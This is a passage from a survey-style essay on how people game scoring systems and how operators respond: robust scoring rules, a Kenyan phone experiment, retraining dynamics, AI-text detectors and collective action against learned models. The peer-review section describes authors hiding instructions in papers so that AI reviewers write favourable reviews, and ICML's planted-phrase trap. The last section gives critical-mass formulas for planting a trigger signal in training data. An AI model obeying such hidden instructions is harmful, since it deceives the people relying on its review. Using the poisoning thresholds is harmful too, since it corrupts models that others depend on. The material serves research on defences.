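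That rule is hard to stick to. Once the weight of 0.40 is in use, candidates game A less, and a fresh analysis of the results would give best-fitting weights of 0.50 for A and only 0.25 for B. Switching to those weights would cut the error from 0.26 to 0.25 until candidates noticed, and then raise it to about 0.29. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves a general version of this for a single measure. A fixed point is a weight that is still the best fit to the data people produce in response to it. If the fixed point is 0.7, an operator who uses 0.7 and refits the rule gets 0.7 again. The best weight for an operator who can commit to it is lower than the fixed point, so the operator has to keep giving the measure less weight than the best fit to its own data.

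Not every operator can commit to this. In their slides for *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik give search engines, Amazon's product rankings and government programmes as examples of systems whose designers can. Lenders and universities compete, so one that ignored useful information in a credit score or test result would lose out to rivals that used it. Improving accuracy there would take regulation or an agreement among the competitors.

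Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies a way round this problem, in which an intermediary combines several features into one score and passes on only the score. The most accurate score underweights some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and overweights others, so that the score is still right on average. Ball shows that a lender makes better decisions when it sees only the score, because it would be tempted to correct the weights if it saw every feature. An employer could apply the same idea by having a vendor supply only the score, without its components.

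The operator needs to know how easy each feature is to fake, and for whom. If skilled people are better at faking a feature, inflating it is a sign of skill, and the best rule may give that feature more weight rather than less.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

The most direct test of such a rule on real people took place in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight wrote the first version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) in 2018, before the experiment. They wanted to imitate the apps that lend money in Kenya based on how applicants use their phones. One swindler had spent months studying such a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they paid people according to what an algorithm predicted about them.

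An app installed on the phones of 1,557 people recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location, but not what anyone said or wrote. Each week the app offered a new challenge. Some weeks' challenges required nothing and paid a small flat amount, and those weeks showed how participants normally used their phones.

In other weeks the app paid for one particular behaviour, and the researchers randomly varied the behaviour and the rate. The online appendix of August 2026 lists, for example, 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent after 6 p.m. and 35 shillings for each day the participant used a photography app. Some participants instead lost money each time they did a particular thing.

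The responses gave the cost of faking each behaviour. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by d costs ½cd², so each further step is harder than the last. Someone who earns p for each action keeps going until the next one costs as much as it pays, which gives

d = p ÷ c.

A large response to a small payment therefore means a low c. For texts sent, c was 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would bring about 29 extra texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so the same payment per call would bring about two extra calls a week. Incoming calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones because they need someone else's help, and the average length of a call hardly changed. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as people at the 10th.

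For the final stage, the researchers built two kinds of rule for predicting characteristics such as income and intelligence. The ordinary rule was a LASSO, a standard method that picks out a few features that predict well in past data. The robust rule chose its weights after simulating how people would respond to them. No rule used more than three features. The two rules for income, in US cents, were:

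- **ordinary:** 301, plus 0.63 per call made, minus 0.40 per text sent, plus 0.07 per text received
- **robust:** 305, plus 0.54 per call made, minus 0.11 per text sent, minus 0.12 per evening text

The robust rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and dropped incoming texts, which are nearly as easy to fake. It changed the weight on calls much less.

The app then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers decided at random how much to tell each participant. About a third of the time, participants learned only which characteristic the app was guessing. The rest of the time, they also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed what they would earn for any amount of calling and texting. The table gives the typical gap, across all the characteristics, between what people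 received and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| People know only the target | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| People know the formula: model's forecast | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| People know the formula: actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Compared with keeping the ordinary rule secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule instead would have raised it by only 9.3%. The robust rule also did better for income alone, but by too little to rule out chance.

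People who knew only the target were poor at guessing what the app rewarded. On average, they changed only 38.5% of the behaviours in the formulas in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the formula. Like the applicants who tried to seem analytical for an AI, they often acted on wrong theories.

The gains are real but probably larger than they would be for most characteristics. Björkegren and colleagues chose characteristics for the final stage partly because the two rules differed enough on them, and they acknowledge that this favours characteristics sensitive to gaming. For income and intelligence, phone use explained less than 3% of the differences between people, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as an ordinary rule that nobody gamed. The model also greatly overestimated how much people would game the ordinary rule. It was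 much better at identifying which rules were vulnerable than at predicting how much damage gaming would do, but choosing a rule depends mainly on knowing which ones are vulnerable.

An operator who can't run such an experiment could ask people to guess its results. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. Their guesses matched the measured costs only loosely, with a correlation of 0.30. In simulations, a rule for income built on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that came from measured costs, but a rule for intelligence achieved none.

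The experiment didn't measure coaching, which would lower the costs. Cost estimates from uncoached people will therefore go out of date, and an operator should repeat a few of the paid challenges when new advice appears.

### Retraining often

Many companies skip the measurement and refit the scorer to new data from time to time. This needs no theory of how people game the score, and it picks up tricks the operator has never heard of. But it needs fresh cases whose true quality the operator knows, and each refit corrects only mistakes the previous version made.

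Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) gave the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if using it changes the thing it predicts, as when a published scoring rule changes what candidates submit. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about, so refitting leaves it unchanged. Frankel and Kartik's fixed point is one example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable rule if

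ε < γ ÷ β.

ε is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the rule, γ is how sharply the error curves as the rule moves away from its best setting, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change when the rule or the data change. Roughly, retraining settles when people respond mildly to changes in the rule, but may never settle if they respond strongly.

The testing company's two measures show both outcomes. If it starts with the rule fitted to honest data and refits after each exam, the weight on A goes from 0.67 to 0.35, then 0.53, 0.42 and 0.49, and eventually settles at 0.46. But suppose that faking A were four times as easy, so that the 1.25 in the inflation formula became 5. Candidates would then inflate A so much that the next version almost ignored it. They would stop bothering, A would look trustworthy again, and the following version would restore its weight.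 The weight would end up alternating between 0.62 and 0.05 for ever. (The change happens when the number in the formula passes about 2.6.)

The operator could easily miss this. Each time the weight returns to 0.62, the error on the data used to fit the rule is about 0.19, which looks excellent. Once candidates respond, the error is 3.8, nearly four times what the operator would get by giving everyone the average mark. Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three features, which they designed to make gaming very damaging. After a thousand rounds of retraining, the rule was still swinging between two versions. Both fitted their own training data well, but their errors in use were about 8,400 and 1,100. The robust rule's error was 6.9. An operator should therefore judge each version by how it performs on the next round of submissions.

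Changing the weights in smaller steps can stop the swings. If the testing company moved each weight only halfway to its newly fitted value, the weight on A would settle near 0.23, even in the case where it would otherwise alternate forever. The error would then be 0.38, close to the best possible rule's 0.37. Fitting the rule to all past data, not just the latest round, also reduces the swings, but in Björkegren and colleagues' simulation this still took several rounds and produced a worse rule than the robust method.

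Even with realistic costs, more retraining isn't always better. When the researchers simulated it with the costs they had measured in Kenya, about four rounds brought the ordinary method close to the robust one. Further rounds made it worse, slightly for income and much more for intelligence, where it ended up worse than with no retraining. Retraining also undoes deliberate underweighting. An operator who sets A's weight at 0.40 will lose the benefit the first time an automatic update refits it.

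### Giving every applicant the same help

All these methods try to make a trick less rewarding. If the trick is using a chatbot to polish a truthful résumé, the operator can instead give everyone that help. Lee Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Two Tickets Are Better Than One* for hiring when some applicants have better language models than others. The employer has its own language model rewrite each submitted résumé and considers both versions, so an applicant who used a weak model, or none, gets a second chance with a good one.

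Suppose a qualified applicant's résumé passes the screen 80% of the time after a strong model rewrites it, and 50% of the time after a weak one does. The employer adds its own rewrite, which also passes 80% of the time, and interviews anyone with at least one version that passes. If the two versions pass or fail independently, the chance of an interview rises to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) for an applicant who used the strong model and 90% (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) for one who used the weak model. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6, and a second rewrite by the employer would reduce it to about 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that with enough of these rewrites, the decision no longer depends on which model the applicant could use.

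Unqualified applicants get a second ticket too, so the employer may need a stricter pass mark. The paper's main guarantee is that the second ticket makes hiring fairer and more accurate if the employer first makes sure no unqualified applicant passes and then accepts as many qualified ones as it can. The guarantee doesn't cover employers that tolerate some bad hires. The employer does the extra work, so applicants don't have to spend anything, whereas under the subsidised coaching that Hu and colleagues studied, candidates could end up spending more to clear a higher mark.

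The choice of rewriting model needs care. Xu and colleagues found that many models prefer their own text, so an employer that used the same model to rewrite and screen résumés would give every applicant a version in the style the screener favours. That could cancel the advantage of applicants who had guessed the right chatbot, though it would be worth testing first. The rewriter must also not invent experience, or the employer would be adding false claims to honest résumés. The scheme gives every résumé the same polish, but it can't recover information that polish has hidden. If clear writing used to show which applicants were careful, the employer will need another way to find that out, such as a short supervised task.

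## Judging detectors, bans and penalties by what people do next

Redesigning a score reduces gaming but seldom ends it, so many operators also try to detect and punish it. They usually choose a detector for its accuracy on old submissions, written by people who had no reason to evade it. Once a flag has consequences, people change how they work, as Pearson's candidates did when they switched to new templates. A detector that did well in tests can therefore increase the behaviour the operator wanted to stop, or make submissions worse.

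### How writers respond to a detector

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model this for people who write with a language model. Each writer decides what share of the work to give the language model and how much to edit the result. The detector measures one trait of the text, such as the number of stock phrases, and flags anything above a threshold. Writers choose whatever gives the highest value of

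quality − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of editing.

Text from the language model has more of the trait than the writer's own text, but it may be better in other ways. Removing the trait always takes more effort than the gain in quality is worth, so writers in the model edit only if there is a detector.

Some writers respond to a detector by using a chatbot more. Suppose Maya can write an essay herself or have a chatbot write it. The chatbot argues slightly better but uses twice as many stock phrases as she does, and each phrase lowers the essay's quality by one point. Removing the phrases takes 5 points of effort for a close reading, plus half a point per phrase. The detector flags any essay that contains a stock phrase, and the penalty is 10 points.

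| | Maya writes it | The chatbot writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the argument | 10 | 11 |
| Loss from stock phrases | 4 | 8 |
| Effort of writing | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff without a detector | 4 | 3 |
| Effort of removing every phrase | 7 | 9 |
| Payoff with a detector | 1 | 2 |

Without a detector, Maya writes the essay herself, because the chatbot's stock phrases outweigh its advantages. With a detector, she would have to edit either essay closely to remove all the phrases, so she may as well use the chatbot's, which has the better argument and saves her the writing. Any penalty above 2 leads to the same choice, so a harsher one would not make her write her own essays again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that a detector can have this effect however severe the penalty is, unless editing is impossible or the flagged trait makes writing better, as polish does. But a detector that penalises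 polish gives people a reason to add typing errors, and tools already exist for that.

Other writers respond to a detector by using the language model less, and their work gets worse. Suppose Leo's chatbot scores 16 for its argument, while Leo scores 10 for his, and his other numbers are the same as Maya's. This time he loses 3 points for each phrase he edits, and the detector allows up to six phrases. Without a detector, Leo lets the chatbot write everything, and the essay's quality is 16 − 8 = 8. With the detector, his best plan is to write half of the essay himself. The mixed essay scores 13 for its argument, contains six phrases and passes unedited, but its quality is only 7.

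The flagged trait changes more predictably. Leo's essays contained four stock phrases before he had a chatbot, eight once he used one, and six after the detector arrived. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that access to a language model never reduces the trait and that a detector never increases it. With the detector, stock phrases became rarer in both students' essays, although Maya used the chatbot more and Leo used it less. An operator that judged its detector by the decline in stock phrases would count both students as successes.

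Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in computer science abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. They sampled 3,000 abstracts a month from 2013 to 2025 and compared nine overlapping three-year windows. In each window they picked the 100 words whose use had changed most, had a language model sort them into style words and topic words, and counted those that rose and then fell. The window from October 2022 to September 2025, which covers the release of ChatGPT, had far more style words that rose and then fell than any earlier window, while the number of topic words changed much less. Writers may have removed words that readers had come to associate with chatbots, such as "delve", but newer chatbots may also use those words less. The researchers don't claim to have separated these two explanations.

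The theorems prove that writers like Maya and Leo can exist, but not that they are common. The model also assumes that everyone knows the exact threshold and that chatbot text is no harder to edit than one's own. The model gives operators reasons to measure how much people use AI and how good their work is, separately from the trait the detector flags.

### Hidden instructions and rewritten papers

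Academic peer review is a useful case because some conferences publish both their rules and what happened when they enforced them. Many reviewers already use AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as AI-generated. Authors therefore have a reason to write for AI reviewers even where the rules forbid AI reviewing.

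*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) describes 18 arXiv papers that, in July 2025, contained hidden instructions in white or microscopic text telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Seven used exactly the same wording, and three others shared a detailed outline for a review with major strengths and trivial weaknesses. Lin sees these near-identical texts as a sign that authors passed them on. Similar searches of four other preprint sites and of published papers found no hidden instructions. The true number is probably higher, because authors could submit a paper for review with the instructions and delete them before posting it publicly.

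The idea of hiding instructions for AI reviewers in papers seems to have come from researchers who wanted to expose the weakness. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces it to a social media post and a paper from late 2024, neither of which was meant for cheating. By November 2026 the practice had reached a biomechanics journal. Taylor & Francis retracted an article there for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors had confirmed inserting the instructions.

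How well hidden instructions work depends on what the reviewer asks the AI for. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden instructions raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, though, they made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

Authors can also raise AI scores without hiding anything. Baumann and colleagues took 60 ICLR papers, gave each one and its AI review to a language model, and asked for a rewrite. They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. On average, scores rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 without any new experiments, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as adding hedges and words like "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support. Some of the gain may still have come from clearer writing, and most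 conferences let authors use AI for that.

Weak papers appear to gain the most from rephrasing. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), a combination of rephrasing strategies raised scores by at least 1.25 points for papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and by about 0.75 for borderline papers. Rephrasing therefore makes weak papers harder to tell from better ones, even if few weak papers gain enough to be accepted.

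### What the conferences did in 2026

The main AI conferences chose different rules. AAAI added an AI review without a score to each paper's human reviews. ICLR allowed AI if authors and reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors insist on reviewers who had agreed to use no AI, as ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's chairs required people to write these papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes.

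Three of these conferences have published enforcement figures. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for ICML. The ICLR and NeurIPS figures come from the organisers' own reports (ICLR, 2026; NeurIPS, 2026).

| Conference | Who broke the rule, and how | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to | Planted phrases in the review, checked by a person | 795 reviews deleted, 497 papers rejected |
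| ICLR | Authors who cited works that don't exist | Automated search, then checks by at least three people | Part of 779 rejections for all violations |
| NeurIPS position papers | Authors who had AI write the text | Detector score, plus authors' declarations and other submissions | 178 papers rejected, 123 asked for proof |

ICML hid an instruction in each paper for any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests, most language models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The method was easy to defeat and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, but still caught about 1% of all reviews. That is a minimum, because a reviewer who rewrote the AI's text or removed the instruction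 would not have been caught.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also forbids authors from hiding instructions for AI. The conference may reject every paper by an author who does so, whether or not the co-authors knew. None of the three enforcement reports lists how many authors a conference punished for this, so their figures can't show whether the ban worked.

### Whether it is cheating to fool a reviewer who breaks the rules

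If a reviewer keeps a promise not to use AI, an author's hidden instruction asking for praise does nothing. The author can therefore argue that it affects only reviewers who are already cheating, and that authors have few other remedies. One author told Philosophy News that their paper was rejected after a review that looked entirely AI-written. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, but the editors didn't find a replacement for the third.

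Lin replies that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by making the AI review a different paper. The instructions in the 18 papers were all requests for favourable treatment. If such an instruction works, the reviewer goes unpunished and the author gets a better score than equally good authors with the same kind of reviewer. Lin calls this a questionable research practice, a less serious category than fabricating data, partly because some authors may have copied the text naively.

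Lin's answer is stronger, because the author has raised the score without improving the paper, and that is gaming regardless of what the reviewer did. The reviewer's misconduct makes the author less blameworthy, and the conference owes the author a fresh review, but the inflated score is still inaccurate. Setting traps is better left to organisers, who can plant them in every paper and act on what they find. But when NeurIPS hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

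### The missing evidence about what people did next

The enforcement figures show how many people broke the rules, but not how many changed their behaviour because of the rules. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 230 sources, found the same gap across the field. Many controlled experiments show that people can evade detectors, for example by paraphrasing, but the survey found little direct evidence of how authors respond after a real conference or journal adopts a policy. Studies rarely follow the whole sequence, in which a venue introduces a defence, people respond, and the venue adjusts.

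The closest evidence the survey cites is He and Bu's finding that AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without AI policies. The policies may have done little, or the journals that adopted them might otherwise have seen faster growth. Ruling out the second explanation would require knowing when each journal adopted its policy and what the trend was before.

Simple comparisons of the NeurIPS figures can easily mislead, because they don't show what would have happened to position papers without the rule. The organisers used a detector called Pangram, which splits a paper into passages and reports the percentage that it classifies as AI-generated. The share of position papers scoring at least 90% rose from 11.9% in 2025 to 42.7% in 2026, the year the track introduced its rule. In another NeurIPS track, which the rule did not cover, the share rose from 0.8% to 9.3%. The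 increase for position papers was larger in percentage points (31 against 8.5), which would suggest that the rule backfired, but smaller as a ratio (3.6-fold against nearly 12-fold), which would suggest that it held AI use back.

### Who is wrongly accused, and what an appeal needs

NeurIPS also showed how much depends on a detector's settings. To avoid accusing authors over small amounts of AI text, the chairs shortened the passages from roughly 300 words to 100. The share of position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, though nobody had changed a word of any paper. The chairs then set several thresholds:

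- At 90% or more, they rejected the paper without an ordinary appeal.
- At 80% or more, they did the same if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors. Otherwise, authors scoring between 80% and 90% could submit evidence.
- At 50% or more, they rejected the paper without an ordinary appeal if the authors had said they used no AI, or had said nothing.

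The last threshold accounted for 22 of the 178 rejections. It makes sense if the detector is right, because the authors who denied using AI were then lying. But an author who truthfully denied using AI, and whose prose still scores as machine-written, faces the lowest threshold and has no ordinary appeal.

Such cases are probably rare. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored 50% or more, although the true rate could be as high as 1.9% by the 3 ÷ n rule. The evidence is thinner for authors who use AI in permitted ways. The chairs tested each kind of AI use on ten passages, and the detector flagged none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26% per passage, though a whole paper would need many false alarms to reach a threshold.

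False alarms are more common for some writers than for others. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which detectors were more likely to flag people writing in a second language, and in which commercial detectors mistook some permitted AI polishing for fully AI-generated text. People writing in a second language also have more reason to ask for that polishing, so both errors probably affect many of the same people.

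ICML's evidence was much stronger, because an honest reviewer would almost never write both planted phrases by chance. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. But rejecting a reviewer's paper also punishes its other authors, who may have done nothing wrong.

A fair appeal depends on whether innocent people can prove their innocence. NeurIPS asked authors for an online version history, with a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after them and the final paper. Authors also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. An honest author who saved over the same file can't supply those drafts, so an operator that wants such records should tell people before they start writing. An accusation of inventing a reference is easier to answer, because the author can produce the cited work. ICLR's search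 wrongly flagged some real papers because the authors had translated their titles into English.

An appeal also needs a reviewer other than the original decision-maker, access to the exact evidence, and a deadline before the operator gives the places away. Exam candidates usually have no drafts to show, so a supervised retest is a fairer way for them to clear themselves.

### When a warning works better than a ban

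The conference reports don't compare warnings with bans, so the choice has to rest on reasoning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students game their homework, and a detector flags 60 of them along with 18 of the 900 honest students, a false positive rate of 2%. An immediate ban would punish all 18 honest students. If the first flag brings only a warning and the second brings a ban, random errors would lead to a ban for fewer than one of the 18 on average. But if the detector is reacting to how a student naturally writes, it may flag most of them again. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as asking the student to explain the work.

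The drawback of a warning is that gamers go unpunished the first time. If it persuades half of the 60 to stop, the detector will catch about 18 of the others next time. Warning first often makes sense for homework or peer review, where the same people return and the operator can watch what they do. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool only after repeated flags for poor reviews. A warning also suits a new rule, or people who may not know they broke one, such as applicants whose résumé template came with hidden text.

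A warning is much less of a deterrent to someone who needs to succeed only once. A candidate who gets a visa by gaming an exam has no reason to care about the next attempt. The exam operator can withhold the score and offer a free supervised retake, which removes the benefit of gaming the exam without accusing anyone of cheating. A ban is easier to justify when strong evidence shows a deliberate act that harmed other people, such as an agreement between reviewers to favour each other's papers.

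Making a ban harsher can deter people who think they probably won't be caught. But if they can edit their work until it passes, as Maya can, a harsher ban doesn't affect them and hurts only people the detector wrongly flags.

### A trial that would show the net effect

Conferences have run randomised trials of AI help for reviewers. Baumann and colleagues report that organisers at NeurIPS in 2026 randomly assigned volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured help. Senior reviewers then assessed the reviews without knowing which group each came from. An operator could run a similar test of a detector and its penalties by introducing them in stages.

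Suppose a testing company operates in 40 regions and holds five exam sessions a year. It randomly divides the regions into four groups of ten. No group faces the detector in the first session. Group A starts in the second session, group B in the third, group C in the fourth, and group D after the year ends. In regions that are still waiting, the detector runs silently and nobody acts on its results. Comparing regions within the same session removes the effect of anything that changes everywhere at once, such as the release of a better chatbot.

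The company should randomise regions rather than individual candidates, because candidates who share a coach will soon all know about the detector. Candidates in regions that don't have the detector yet can still hear about it on online forums. If they change their behaviour early, the detector's effect will look smaller than it is, so the company should anonymously survey a sample of them about what they have heard and how they prepared.

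The trial also needs a measure of quality that neither the detector nor the scorer can influence. In every session, the company draws a random sample of everyone who registered, including people it later penalises and people who withdraw. Each takes a short supervised speaking and writing test, which human raters mark without knowing the region, the session or whether the detector flagged the candidate. The company must not use these marks to train or adjust its software, because they would then no longer be an independent check. A conference could instead ask outside experts to judge a random sample of submissions, including those it rejected for breaking the rules.

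An error is then a pass or fail that the supervised test contradicts, and

net effect = change in the error rate where the detector started − change where it had not.

If the error rate falls from 12% to 9% in regions with the detector and from 12% to 11% in regions still waiting for it, the detector has reduced the error rate by two percentage points. Qualified candidates who fail because of a false accusation count as errors, so they make the reduction smaller. The company should also report these failures separately by first language, along with appeals, staff time and candidates' anonymous answers about AI use.

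Reliably distinguishing a 9% error rate from an 11% one takes about 3,500 human-scored candidates in each group, and more if candidates within a region resemble one another. A company that can't afford to score that many could compare average marks instead of errors, which needs a smaller sample but gives less information about wrong decisions.

Group A faces the detector for four sessions, long enough for coaches to respond. If Group A's error rate falls in the first session but matches the waiting regions' rate again by the fourth, the benefit lasted only until people adapted. The company should decide before the trial how large and lasting the benefit must be to justify the false accusations.

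## Working out how large a group must be to change a model that learns from it

When an operator trains its model on data from the people it scores, a group of them can change the scoring rule as well as adapt their submissions to it. Suppose a job platform trains a model on its users' résumés to decide whom to recommend for programming work. If enough programmers add the same unusual symbol, which previously had no effect on recommendations, the model may learn that the symbol marks a programmer and start recommending anyone who uses it.

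A collective is a group whose members change their data or behaviour by a common plan. They need a plan because one person's data is usually too small a part of the training set to affect the model. A scorer's rules also change when its operator refits it to gamed answers, but the people who gamed those answers were each only trying to raise their own score.

### How much of the data a group needs

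The standard theory comes from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Members of the collective supply a fraction α of the training data, so the operator trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the data people would supply without a plan and P* is the members' altered data. The members agree on a change g, such as adding the symbol, and a target label y*, such as "programmer". Their aim, called planting a signal, is for the model f to give the target label to anyone who makes the same change. Their success is

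S(α) = probability that f(g(x)) = y*, for a person x drawn at random from P₀.

If members can change their labels as well as their data, the paper proves that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)] × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that carries the signal by chance. Δ is the largest lead, from 0 to 1, that any other label has over the target label in ordinary data with the signal. ε is the model's inaccuracy, which is 0 for a model that always picks the most common label for each kind of record. The bound requires ε to be below 0.5.

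Suppose the collective supplies 1% of the data, 0.1% of other people use the symbol by chance, and none of them are programmers (so Δ is 1). If the model is perfectly accurate, success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%.

Counting records shows why. Out of 100,000 résumés, 1,000 come from members and carry both the symbol and the target label. About 99 others carry the symbol with a different label. For each kind of résumé with the symbol, the model predicts the more common label, so the 99 can outnumber at most 99 of the 1,000 members. The signal therefore works for at least 90.1% of people, provided the members are a cross-section of the population. If the 99 are distributed across the kinds of résumé as the members are, members outnumber them in every kind and the signal always works.

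The same formula gives the critical mass, the smallest collective that can reach a chosen level of success. The table shows what share of the data is certain to be enough, again assuming Δ is 1 and the model is perfectly accurate.

| Others who show the signal by chance | For 50% success | For 90% success | For 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
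| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If the signal is ten times as rare, the group only has to be about a tenth of the size. A less accurate model is harder to steer. If ε is 0.2, the guarantee in the example falls from 90.1% to 83.5%.

Members often can't change their labels. A shopper who reviews a product chooses both the words and the stars, but an exam candidate writes only the essay, and a human rater supplies the mark. In that case, only members who already have the target label add the signal. For a perfectly accurate model, the guarantee becomes

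S(α) > 1 − [(1 − p) ÷ (pα)] × ξ,

where p is the lowest chance of the target label for any kind of person. With α at 1% and ξ at 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% if p is 0.5, 70% if p is 0.25 and only 10% if p is 0.1. An operator that has its own staff label the training data is therefore much less exposed, though a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the group will fail.

### Experiments with résumés and playlists

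Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. Group members added a rare formatting symbol to their résumés. When they could also change the labels, they consistently controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

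Groups that changed only the text needed more members. The model added the target skill to its tags once about 10% of the people who already had that skill took part, or 1% to 5% of the dataset. These groups didn't consistently make the target skill the model's first choice. They did much better after the researchers randomised some of the labels in the training data, because the rest of the résumé was then less useful for predicting the person's skills.

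In the second experiment, fans try to get a streaming service to recommend a new song by each adding it to one playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated this with a public version of the streaming service Deezer's recommender, trained on 980,000 Spotify playlists. Fans who all put the song at the same fixed position had almost no effect. Small groups did best by placing it next to tracks that few other playlists contain, because a handful of additions can outweigh the rest of the training data on those tracks. The table shows the average results, converted to the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommended the song.

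| Playlists in the group | Share of all playlists | Song at random positions | Song next to rare tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 0% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.86% | 2.1% |

With 200 fans, the song's share of recommendations was about 23 times its share of playlists. The fans need to know which tracks are rare, but they can use public streaming counts instead of the platform's own data. With counts from 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the effect it would have had with full information, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 0.1% of the playlists got about half.

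The recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed, and the song took recommendations away from artists at every level of popularity. An operator that monitors only average accuracy would therefore miss such a campaign. Both experiments drew the members at random and assumed they all followed the plan, so these groups were more effective than most real ones would be.

### What holds groups back

Joining a collective takes effort, and people who stay out may still get much of the benefit. Hardt and colleagues model this with a cost c, measured as a fraction of what complete success is worth, and a share γ of the benefit that goes to non-members. Joining is then worthwhile if

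S(α) > c ÷ (1 − γ).

Suppose the platform promotes any seller who uses the group's signal, and promotion is worth $100 a month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) shows that members then gain at least $100 times the success rate. If joining costs $10 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, joining pays once the success rate passes 50%. The group needs about 0.2% of the data to guarantee that rate if 0.1% of others show the signal by chance. Members who join before then do so at a loss, but afterward everybody has a reason to join. If outsiders got 95% of the benefit, joining would never pay, however well the plan worked.

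*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who coordinate across platforms and countries, cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that groups with a shared interest often end in "collective inaction". Olson thought such groups needed leaders, an organisation or rewards for taking part to avoid this.

Members who do join may follow the plan badly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong symbol and a random label. For a group with 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as these mistakes became more common. A group half that size with 10% of its members making mistakes had more success than the larger group with 40% making them.

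The larger group did worse even though it supplied 60 correct résumés to a training set of 20,000, compared with 45 from the smaller group. Its other 40 résumés did harm because they linked similar symbols to the wrong labels. When members made mistakes only in the text and got the label right, groups that supplied 0.5% or more of the training set lost little effectiveness. An organiser may therefore gain more from simple instructions than from extra recruits.

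Rival groups can do the same kind of damage. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, add a term for them to the bound. For a perfectly accurate model, the guarantee falls by

share of rivals' data that carries this group's signal × (size of rival groups ÷ size of this group),

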